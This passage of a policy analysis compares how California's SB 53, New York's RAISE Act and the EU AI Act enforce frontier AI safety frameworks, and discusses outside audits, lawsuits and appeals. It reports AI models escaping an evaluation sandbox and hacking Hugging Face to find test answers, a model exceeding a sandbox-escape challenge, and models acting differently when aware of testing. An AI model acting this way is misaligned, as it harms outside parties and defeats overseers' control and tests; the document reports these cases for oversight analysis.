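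The framework must describe, among other things, the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the measures the company applies to reduce that risk, and how the company incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The statute's narrow definition of catastrophic risk covers events, such as a weapons attack or a loss of control over a model, that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

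A company whose framework has no thresholds would therefore break the law. A company that set a threshold far too high probably would not, because the statute requires it to describe its approach but does not set a level of safety that the approach must reach. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) says that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks, but this appears in the law's findings and statements of intent, not among the duties the state can enforce.

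Still, under SB 53 California's Attorney General can seek a civil penalty against a developer that breaks its own safety framework, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. In 2024 such a developer mainly risked embarrassment. The statute also forbids a company from making materially false or misleading statements about its compliance with its framework, unless it made them reasonably and in good faith.

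The drawback is that a precise promise becomes riskier than a vague one. A company that promises to run four named tests before every release breaks the law if it runs only three, while one that promises "appropriate testing" can defend almost anything it does. Exceptions written in advance also make it easier to comply. OpenAI's clause about rivals' high-risk models, for example, lets it adjust its requirements and still comply with its framework. A company may also rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change.

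California's lawmakers could reply that a published framework gives customers, researchers and journalists something to criticise, and that a vague one will look bad beside a competitor's. That may restrain companies that care about their reputation. Publication also gives the state information it would need to write stricter rules later.

### New York, and the threat of federal pre-emption

New York came close to adopting a different rule. The RAISE Act, as the state legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred large developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Because this rule concerned the result, a company could have broken it while following its own safety plan perfectly. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on changes that dropped the ban and brought the law close to California's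 SB 53. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 and will require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in most cases in California. Like SB 53, it will mainly hold companies to frameworks they have written themselves.

Federal law could override, or pre-empt, both state laws. When Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 53, he defended it as necessary "in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework", as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports. The US Senate had voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked for proposals for a federal statute to override them.

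An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so that order left SB 53 in force. If Congress overrode the state laws without imposing similar duties, a company's framework would again be largely a voluntary promise. Federal consumer protection law would still prohibit the company from deceiving customers about its framework, but nothing would require it to have one.

### One company under three regimes

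A hypothetical developer, Alder, follows every rule in its safety code. The code requires it to test each model for dangerous abilities before release, but doesn't require another test when the developer gives the model new tools. Alder's model passes. Six months later, Alder lets the model operate customers' computers without retesting it. Criminals use the new feature to shut down several hospitals, and 60 patients suffer serious injuries.

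The table shows the likely result under each regime if the same hole appeared. The GDPR covers only personal data, so its column applies the law's method of assigning responsibility by analogy.

| | GDPR pattern | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the regulator penalise Alder? | Yes, though following an approved code may reduce the fine | Yes, but Alder has a serious defence | Probably not, if Alder met its reporting and other duties |
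| Is the code's author responsible? | Possibly, for the operations it helped to determine | No, the duties fall on developers | Alder is the author |
| Can the patients claim compensation under this law? | Yes | No, they need other laws | No, they need other laws |

Under the GDPR pattern, Alder would have to show that its own conduct was lawful, and following the code would not prove this. A trade body that wrote and enforced binding rules might share responsibility for the testing procedure. Holding the trade body responsible for the new feature would be harder, just as the Belgian courts did not hold IAB Europe responsible for the auctions. The GDPR gives people a right to compensation from any controller involved in unlawful data use, unless that controller proves it was in no way responsible for the damage.

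Under the AI Act, the Commission could argue that Alder failed to assess and mitigate a systemic risk, regardless of what the code required. Alder would answer that it had relied on a code the Commission called adequate. EU law protects companies that reasonably rely on specific assurances from an authority, but a code is a weak assurance if it includes a disclaimer that following it is not conclusive proof of compliance. The Commission would probably impose a small fine or none, revise the code, and order Alder to fix the model.

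The Act has no compensation scheme, so the patients would have to sue under national law. The EU's new product liability directive may help them, since it treats software as a product and covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer can defend itself under the directive by showing that a defect resulted from obeying legal requirements, but following a voluntary code should not count as obeying a legal requirement.

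In California, Alder complied with its framework, which addressed every subject on SB 53's list. Alder would have to report the attack to the state and could be penalised if it didn't. But the Attorney General could not use SB 53 to punish it for writing a poor testing rule. Whistleblowers can sue under the act, according to Steptoe, but injured patients cannot.

The patients could still sue for negligence, and American courts have long refused to treat an industry's usual practice as a complete defence. In a classic 1932 case, the owner of the tugboat *T.J. Hooper* lost barges in a storm after failing to provide working radios that would have picked up a weather warning. Hardly any other tug company supplied radios, but the appeals court held the owner liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution. A jury could reach the same conclusion about retesting. The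 patients would also have to prove that Alder's omission caused their injuries, which is difficult when criminals carried out the attack.

### Should following a code protect a company?

Some lawmakers want to give companies in Alder's position more protection through a safe harbour, a rule that shields those who follow a recognised code from some or all liability. A 2025 California bill, SB 813, originally proposed one for AI developers certified by approved private bodies. A narrower Ohio law from 2018 gives companies that follow a recognised cybersecurity framework a defence against some lawsuits over data breaches.

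Certainty is a good argument for giving legal protection to companies that follow an official code. An engineer can't easily tell from a phrase like "state of the art" how many tests are enough, and a company that has done everything the code asks has some reason to feel cheated if a regulator then demands more. Protection also attracts signatories. Stronger legal protection might have persuaded more trade bodies, possibly including IAB Europe, to seek approval for GDPR codes. Small developers would benefit most, since they can't afford to pay for their own legal analysis of every duty.

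But a safe harbour can make it lawful to exploit a gap in the code. If the TCF had come with full immunity in 2018, vendors could have claimed a legitimate interest in profiling until someone withdrew the protection, and users would have had no legal claim against them. Immunity also removes a company's financial reason to fix a gap it has noticed. Suppose retesting would cost Alder $2 million and prevent a 1% chance of causing $500 million of harm. The expected harm is $5 million, so Alder should retest if it would have to pay for that harm. With full immunity, Alder would spend $2 million on retesting and save nothing.

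A weaker safe harbour need not have this effect. If the law only presumed that Alder had been careful, and victims could overcome the presumption half the time, Alder's expected liability would be $2.5 million and retesting would still save it money. Lawmakers could also deny protection to a company that knew about the hole, or protect companies from fines but not from claims by injured people. The last option seems the fairest for AI codes, because the victims had no part in choosing the code. It would give companies less certainty than they want, since a single catastrophe could cost far more in compensation than in fines.

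Any safe harbour also depends on someone checking the code and the bodies that administer it. American law on children's online privacy treats companies as compliant if they follow an industry programme approved by the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency. In 2021 the agency removed one such programme, run by Aristotle, from its approved list after warning that Aristotle might not be monitoring the programme's members closely enough. The agency could do so because it had approved the programme and kept the power to withdraw that approval.

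## Would anyone notice if a company broke its AI safety code?

It depends on the promise. If a company failed to publish a document it had promised, outsiders would notice quickly. If it skipped a test on a model that only its own staff use, outsiders might never find out. Researchers could catch phone apps ignoring users' refusals by monitoring the data that left the phone, but nobody outside an AI company can monitor how it trains a model in the same way. The public depends on what the company publishes, on employees who speak up and, increasingly in 2026, on a few auditors whom some companies have let in.

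### What outsiders can and cannot see

Anyone can compare a company's safety framework with its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models to describe its tests and safeguards. Anyone can also test the released models. Some companies publish more, such as Anthropic, whose risk report of August 2026 ran to 186 pages.

But the company writes all these documents and decides which test results go into them. Outsiders can't see its training runs or its unreleased models, which may be well ahead of the public ones. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace, but that this argument fails when the internal models are included.

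Incident reports should fill some of this gap, but an episode in July 2026 showed how much California's SB 53 leaves out. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives OpenAI's account. To measure how well its models could hack, the company switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. It confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only link to the outside was a service that fetches software packages. The models found an unknown flaw in that service, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools, because they reasoned that it might hold the answers to their test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to the test.

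SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report this incident. According to KQED, the duty covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Reports go to a state office, not to the public. The law's author, state senator Scott Wiener, calls the omission a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI has since proposed a stricter law that would require monitoring of models during training and evaluation, in case they try to get past another organisation's security (Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

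OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway, and Anthropic has disclosed that when a researcher challenged an early version of its Mythos model to escape a sandbox, the model went further than asked. KQED found no other leading developer that had announced a containment failure, but rightly adds that the others may have had some, so disclosing a failure makes a company look less safe than one that hides its own.

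Sometimes the company itself doesn't notice a failure. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of Anthropic's report, describes an eleven-month gap in the company's classifiers, the software that screens for dangerous uses. Anthropic did not notice the gap at first, and outsiders had even less chance of spotting it. After finding it, Anthropic revised a past rating of chemical and biological risk.

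Employees can see much more, but they may lose their jobs if they speak up. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI fired safety researchers over what it called a "breach of trust". CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* reports the researchers' warning that their colleagues will now be afraid to raise concerns. Nolan (2026) argues in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that the firings show that AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. OpenAI may have had good grounds to dismiss the researchers, but the firings could still deter their colleagues from speaking up.

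### Did companies keep their earlier promises?

The most detailed grading covers an older set of promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments they made to the Biden administration in 2023. It divided each commitment into specific actions and awarded points for those a company had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%.

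Companies scored best on promises that suited them anyway. Twelve of the 16 earned the point for advancing safety research, but only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) earned the point for reporting safety evaluations. The average score for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

A zero for security is hard to interpret because a company with excellent security that publishes nothing about it gets the same score as a company with none. There are also good reasons not to publish the details. These grades therefore measure disclosure at least as much as conduct. The study concludes that future commitments need clearer definitions and some way to verify them publicly.

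Companies can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it. KQED cites the latest AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that assesses nine leading developers. The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain danger levels. The institute campaigns for stricter regulation, but anyone can check this finding by comparing the old text with the new. Openly rewriting a framework in this way would not breach SB 53.

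### The first alleged breach of SB 53

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Chief executive Sam Altman said it was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) explains that the framework requires special safeguards for such models, meant to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards, which would violate the company's own framework and therefore the law.

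OpenAI denied this. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex did not have that ability. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said the new model's system card had clarified it. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI should have clarified the wording before the release. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and saw no ambiguity.

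The two sides also disagreed about the model's capacity for long-range autonomy. OpenAI based its judgment on indirect tests and the opinion of its own experts, and acknowledged it had no definitive way to measure this capacity. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

A court could settle the argument about wording from public documents. OpenAI's position there looks weak, because it announced its narrower reading in the same week that the broader one would have constrained it. But even full access to OpenAI's records might not settle the argument about autonomy. Outsiders noticed the possible breach within days but could not prove it. The state Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

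California acted more openly after the Hugging Face attack. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). The state sued on 15 November. It alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). It also accuses the company of making deceptive safety claims (AP, *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*, 2026). The state still has to prove these allegations.

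A subpoena can force a company to hand over documents, which no private auditor can do. But the state began investigating after the victim had detected an attack and OpenAI had made it public. If the models had escaped and done nothing that anyone noticed, the state might have had no reason to investigate.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The evaluator METR has looked further inside an AI company than most outsiders have. It wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. When models help build their successors, there is less time to check each new model, and Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this acceleration.

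Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises how METR worked at Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic could decline individual requests.

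Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate drew partly on an index that combines many benchmark results into one score. In METR's main analysis, that score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable assumptions gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up.

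METR could also read the private version of Anthropic's August risk report. Brinsa (2026) compares the two versions in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the public report, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private one, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report.

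A factor of 1.97 is strictly less than two, but someone who read only the public sentence could not have known how close the company's estimate was, or that the company was unsure. METR suggested that describing the speed-up as roughly two would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

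The audit therefore caught something that nobody could have found from outside, but it did so 83 days after the report came out. METR could also show the public little of its evidence, because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about risk. METR could state its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence that were missing, but it admitted that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

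Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the details could help other developers move faster. That is plausible, and a company worried about a race has some cause to keep such details from its rivals. But Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence could support several interpretations, so other experts who saw it might have reached a different conclusion.

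### How an outside audit works

*Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) defines an audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. Few audits had met that definition when the paper appeared. Most outside assessments used only public information and products, and developers had a large say over the scope, timing and publication of the others.

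In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", and Altman then made a similar promise for OpenAI. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the organisations that would work inside the company. The terms these groups have published show how such an audit works.

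METR took no money from Anthropic, only free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce also refuses payment, though OpenAI provides computing power, equipment and desks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it.

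Conflicts of interest can be social as well as financial. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that a financial auditor with such ties would have to withdraw. That standard may be hard to meet in a field with so few experts, but the objection is fair, because readers who can't see the evidence have to trust the people who have seen it.

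Transluce can send only people OpenAI approves. For six weeks from early December, they can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read the models' written reasoning. They can also review selected safety tests, many transcripts and the documents in which OpenAI argues that a model is safe. They may request more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce will publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

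Transluce says that this is not comparable to an employee's access. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project, in which six people will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them. But if an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and only two seem able to talk to staff.

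OpenAI answered that no standards for this kind of assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but considers it well short of what Altman promised. The limits on access could also affect the results. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported that Apollo might be unable to determine whether OpenAI's models can act against users, or whether safeguards would detect such behaviour.

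OpenAI sees the report by Transluce, the auditor, before publication and can ask for non-public information to be removed. Transluce may not publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can say whether the restrictions affected its conclusions. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full version.

Redaction doesn't always matter much. METR produced its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* as a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and stated that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. The restriction on internal models is more troubling, because the public has no other way to learn about them.

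A bad finding has no automatic consequences. Transluce can take a dispute about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the board committee, but its terms give it no power to delay a release. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's previous risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a staff survey that offered little evidence. METR could not make Anthropic correct the report.

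A finding can still have consequences. According to NPR, METR's November assessment raised concerns about how close the leading companies are to AI that builds its own successors, and some people in the field called for new regulation. Mowshowitz quotes a METR researcher who thought Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". In California, a published audit could also help the Attorney General prove that a company had misled people about following its framework.

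Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Gyges objects that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. This is the main weakness of the comparison, because a bank cannot remove its supervisors.

### How does this compare with the TCF's compliance programme?

| | TCF vendor programme | Outside audits of AI developers in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
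| Who checks | IAB Europe, which also wrote the rules | Separate organisations that the developer chooses |
| Who pays | IAB Europe, with income from participants' fees | METR and Transluce accept no fee; the developer supplies computing power |
| What the checker can examine | What vendors do on live websites | Internal data, test results and some unreleased models |
| Does the checker need permission? | No | Yes, for entry and for each extra request |
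| What the public learns | A suspended vendor disappears from the public vendor list | The auditor's conclusions, with evidence the developer agrees to release |
| What follows a breach | Time to repair the fault, then suspension | Nothing automatic |

The AI audits are better at finding a hidden breach. METR could see a good deal of what happened inside Anthropic, whereas IAB Europe could not see what happened on a vendor's servers. The TCF programme was lenient, but it was better placed to punish a breach because IAB Europe could suspend a vendor and METR could not suspend anything.

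The AI auditors are also more independent than IAB Europe, since they didn't write the frameworks they are checking. But IAB Europe could visit a website whenever it liked, while an AI company can keep an auditor away from an embarrassing project without breaking any rule, and the auditor may not know that the project exists. Transluce's promise to list refused requests is useful but incomplete, because Transluce can only request things it has heard of.

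The nuclear industry's inspectors made long visits to each plant and had a powerful federal regulator to report to. The White House Accord promises outside auditors by the end of 2026, which may make inspections more common among AI companies, but it doesn't give the auditors anyone outside the company to report to.

### Are a few developers easier to check than hundreds of vendors?

AI companies are clearly easier to check than advertising vendors in one respect, because there are far fewer of them. METR's visit to Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks. At that rate, checking the six companies that signed the Accord would take about three person-years, which a small team could finish in a few months. Checking all 953 TCF vendors as closely would take about 500 person-years. Each large AI developer also gets far more attention from journalists, rivals and campaigners. The Midas Project compared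 a new system card with OpenAI's framework within days, and probably few vendors' declarations have ever been read as carefully.

But the calculation makes the AI case look better than it is, because METR investigated only one question. A full safety framework also covers weapons, cyberattacks, security against theft and more, and the questions have to be answered again for every new model. Because there are few developers, auditors also depend more on each one. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and losing access to either would remove a large part of what it can study.

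The usual counterargument is that outsiders can measure a consent signal but not a model's safety. The researchers who tested apps knew what should happen after a refusal and could count the failures. AI safety has few tests like that. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, says in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. A model may do well on a safety test only because training taught it to do well on that test. Apollo Research has also found that models behave differently when they are aware of being tested.

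Cotra worries that it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing", since companies rarely make safety claims precise enough to confirm or refute. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex supports this concern, because much of it depended on an ability that OpenAI could not directly measure.

The consent framework and AI safety codes differ less than they seem to in how easily compliance can be checked. Outsiders could measure only part of the consent system, because they lost sight of the data once it reached the first recipient. And many promises in AI safety codes are about what the company does, not how safe the model is. An auditor with access to internal records can find out whether a company ran a promised test before release, who approved the result and whether the promised safeguard was switched on. This is ordinary auditing and doesn't require a science of AI risk. It can show that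 a company followed its code, but a company could do that perfectly and still release a dangerous model.

Even these simpler checks require someone to see the records. Companies have a good commercial reason to keep them from rivals, but that reason is weaker when a regulator can protect confidential information. SB 53 already requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from models they use internally, but the companies write those summaries themselves. A regulator that had received both versions of Anthropic's August report could have compared them on the day of publication instead of waiting for METR.

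## Would appeals hold up enforcement against an AI company?

Appeals would probably delay enforcement less under the EU's AI Act than they did in the Belgian case. The European Commission's decisions normally stay in force while a company challenges them, and the challenge goes straight to the EU courts. In California, the state usually has to win a lawsuit before a company must change anything, so most of the delay comes before a court issues an order. In both places, the model could easily be out of use before the case ends.

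### What the AI Office has done so far

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has been able to enforce the Act against their developers since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and test models. Under *Article 93* of the Act, the Commission may also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

The Commission's legal right of access is much wider than any access private auditors have obtained. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the procedure for these cases, allows it to demand every level of access that the developer's own employees have, including access to the model's weights. It can also require the developer to stop logging what the officials do. But the AI Office may not have enough people to use these powers often. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to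 explosion of AI risks with a new team*, puts its new enforcement team at 38 people.

So far the AI Office has mainly asked questions. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to 24 August and says developers of the most advanced models got extra questions about their safety duties. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, counts more than 30 recipients but dates the requests to 1 September.

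Two of the inquiries look more serious. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents had hacked outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient. As of early December, the Commission does not seem to have fined any model developer or found one in breach of the Act.

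### Which causes of delay could return?

The longest wait in the Belgian case was the 547 days the Court of Justice took to answer the Market Court's questions. There is no such step under the AI Act, because a developer challenges a Commission decision directly in the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts. The developer can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law.

But the legal questions will be just as new. The Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and Constantin reports that lawyers think this exemption covers the two hacking incidents, since both happened during tests. If the Commission acted on the incidents, judges who agreed with those lawyers would overturn its decision. IAB Europe's main defence was also that the law didn't apply to it.

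The Belgian deadline also depended on the approval of an action plan, which both sides challenged. The Commission can avoid this by setting the requirement and the deadline in one decision. It did so in 2017, when it fined Google for favouring its own shopping service in search results and gave the company 90 days to stop. Google fought the decision until September 2024 and lost, but it had already changed its shopping results in September 2017. Rivals complained that the change was inadequate.

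The AI Act has a procedure similar to the action plan. A developer may offer commitments during talks with the AI Office, and the Commission may then make them binding. IAB Europe went to court against its own offer, even though a company seems unlikely to do so.

Mistakes by the regulator could also delay enforcement again. If the Commission gets a fine wrong, the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it, much as the Market Court repaired the Belgian decision. The EU courts can't rewrite other measures in this way, so if they annulled a badly reasoned order to withdraw a model, the Commission would have to start over.

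A regulator can legally choose to delay enforcement. The Belgian authority paused it twice, though no court had ordered it to. The Commission would be tempted to do the same if a developer warned that it might have to rebuild a model for nothing, and the American government, which objected to the EU's code, would probably add to the pressure.

### When would a court suspend an order?

Under Article 278 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, challenging a decision in court does not suspend it. The court may order a suspension, but only if the company has an arguable case and would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm before the final judgment. The judge also weighs the company's interests against the public's. Because money can later make up for lost revenue, such a loss rarely counts as irreparable unless it threatens the company's survival.

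In February 2024, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, failed to get a suspension of the decision that placed it under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the market power of large platforms. It could not show that waiting for a judgment would cause it irreparable harm.

In September 2023 the president of the General Court suspended Amazon's duty under the Digital Services Act to publish a library of the advertisements on its site, because Amazon could not take the information back once it was public. Six months later the vice-president of the Court of Justice ended the suspension. He reasoned that the harm from delaying the law's aims, possibly for several years, outweighed the harm to Amazon's commercial interests.

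An AI developer would therefore have its best chance against an order to reveal trade secrets. An order to retest a model or hold back its release mostly costs money. The developer could argue that customers who leave while its model is off the market for a few months may never return, which is plausible in a fast-moving market. But the judge would also have to consider the danger that led to the order.

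Fines work more slowly. *Article 101*, in the European Commission's text, allows the Commission to fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission usually lets a company that appeals provide a bank guarantee instead of paying immediately, so it may not collect the money for years. But a developer can't use an appeal to outlast the Commission's five-year deadline for imposing a fine, because that period pauses while the decision is before the EU courts.

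### How many models would an appeal outlast?

On 16 November 2023, ByteDance sued over its designation, and it lost in the General Court on 17 July 2024 after a fast-track procedure. Zalando, a German online retailer, sued on 27 June 2023 over its designation as a very large platform under the Digital Services Act. It lost on 3 September 2025, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*.

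AI models change much faster than that. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, followed by GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and, on 5 February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex, the model in the first SB 53 dispute. That is one new model every 61 days on average. The table applies this rate to each case.

| Case | Period measured | Days | New models in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, Digital Markets Act | Lawsuit to first judgment | 244 | 4 |
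| Zalando, Digital Services Act | Lawsuit to first judgment | 799 | 13 |
| IAB Europe, GDPR | Authority's decision to Market Court's final judgment | 1,197 | 20 |
| Google's shopping service, competition law | Commission's decision to last judgment | 2,632 | 43 |

A dispute about whether a developer tested its model properly would probably take longer than ByteDance's case. The judges there had to decide whether a platform met the criteria for designation, which is simpler than judging a model's abilities from technical evidence. But Google's case shows that a long appeal doesn't have to delay the correction. The delay happens mainly if a court suspends the order or the regulator stops enforcing it.

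### Why California would be slow at the start

Under SB 53, only the Attorney General can seek penalties for breaches of a safety framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any developer that must have a framework. The law provides no daily penalty for failing to fix a violation.

Small penalties can add up if a court counts many violations. Under California's consumer protection laws, which allow up to $2,500 per violation, the state won about $302 million from Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The state sued in May 2016, and the appeals court did not rule until April 2022. OpenAI, at its rate of release, would have released about 35 new models in that time.

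The state can ask for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that a judge may grant before trial. California and three of its cities sued Uber and Lyft on 5 May 2020 for treating their drivers as independent contractors, and got an injunction 97 days later. The companies appealed, and the appeals court suspended the order while it considered the case. It upheld the order on 22 October. Twelve days later, California's voters passed a measure, funded by the companies, that exempted them, and the order never took effect. AI companies could likewise escape a state lawsuit if Congress overrode the state's law before the case ended.

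The effect of an appeal also depends on the type of injunction. In California, an appeal normally suspends an order to do something new, such as monitor models during tests, but not an order to refrain from something, such as releasing a model. A company could therefore find it easier to delay a monitoring order than a ban on release, even though the monitoring order is milder.

### Who can start a case?

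Campaigners, researchers and rights groups started the case against IAB Europe by using their right to complain under the GDPR. They could not do the same for the AI Act's main safety duties. Anyone can use the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*, but only to complain about AI systems that the AI Office supervises. The tool excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55, which contain the rules for general-purpose models. Johnny Ryan or the Panoptykon Foundation could complain that a chatbot manipulates its users, but not that its developer failed to assess whether the underlying model could carry out cyberattacks.

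The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) accepts complaints about those duties, but only from companies that build AI systems on someone else's model. Complainants must give their names, and PPC Land points out that the accused developer can gain access to the file, so a start-up whose product depends on that developer has a reason not to complain. People who work with developers can report violations anonymously. Anyone else can send the AI Office evidence, but only complainants have the right to comment before the Commission closes the case.

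The AI Act probably loses more than it gains by keeping campaigners out. Their exclusion might mean fewer appeals, but without the complainants there might have been no Belgian case.

American campaigners have gone to court instead. On 12 November 2026, the consumer group Public Citizen and three other non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI businesses in San Francisco. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs want to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private plaintiffs challenge unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.

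Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the groups call unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves;
- developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence;
- deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks;
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers;
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

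Much of the evidence comes from the companies' own warnings. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites Anthropic's statement to investors that the entire insurance industry might not be able to cover an AI catastrophe.

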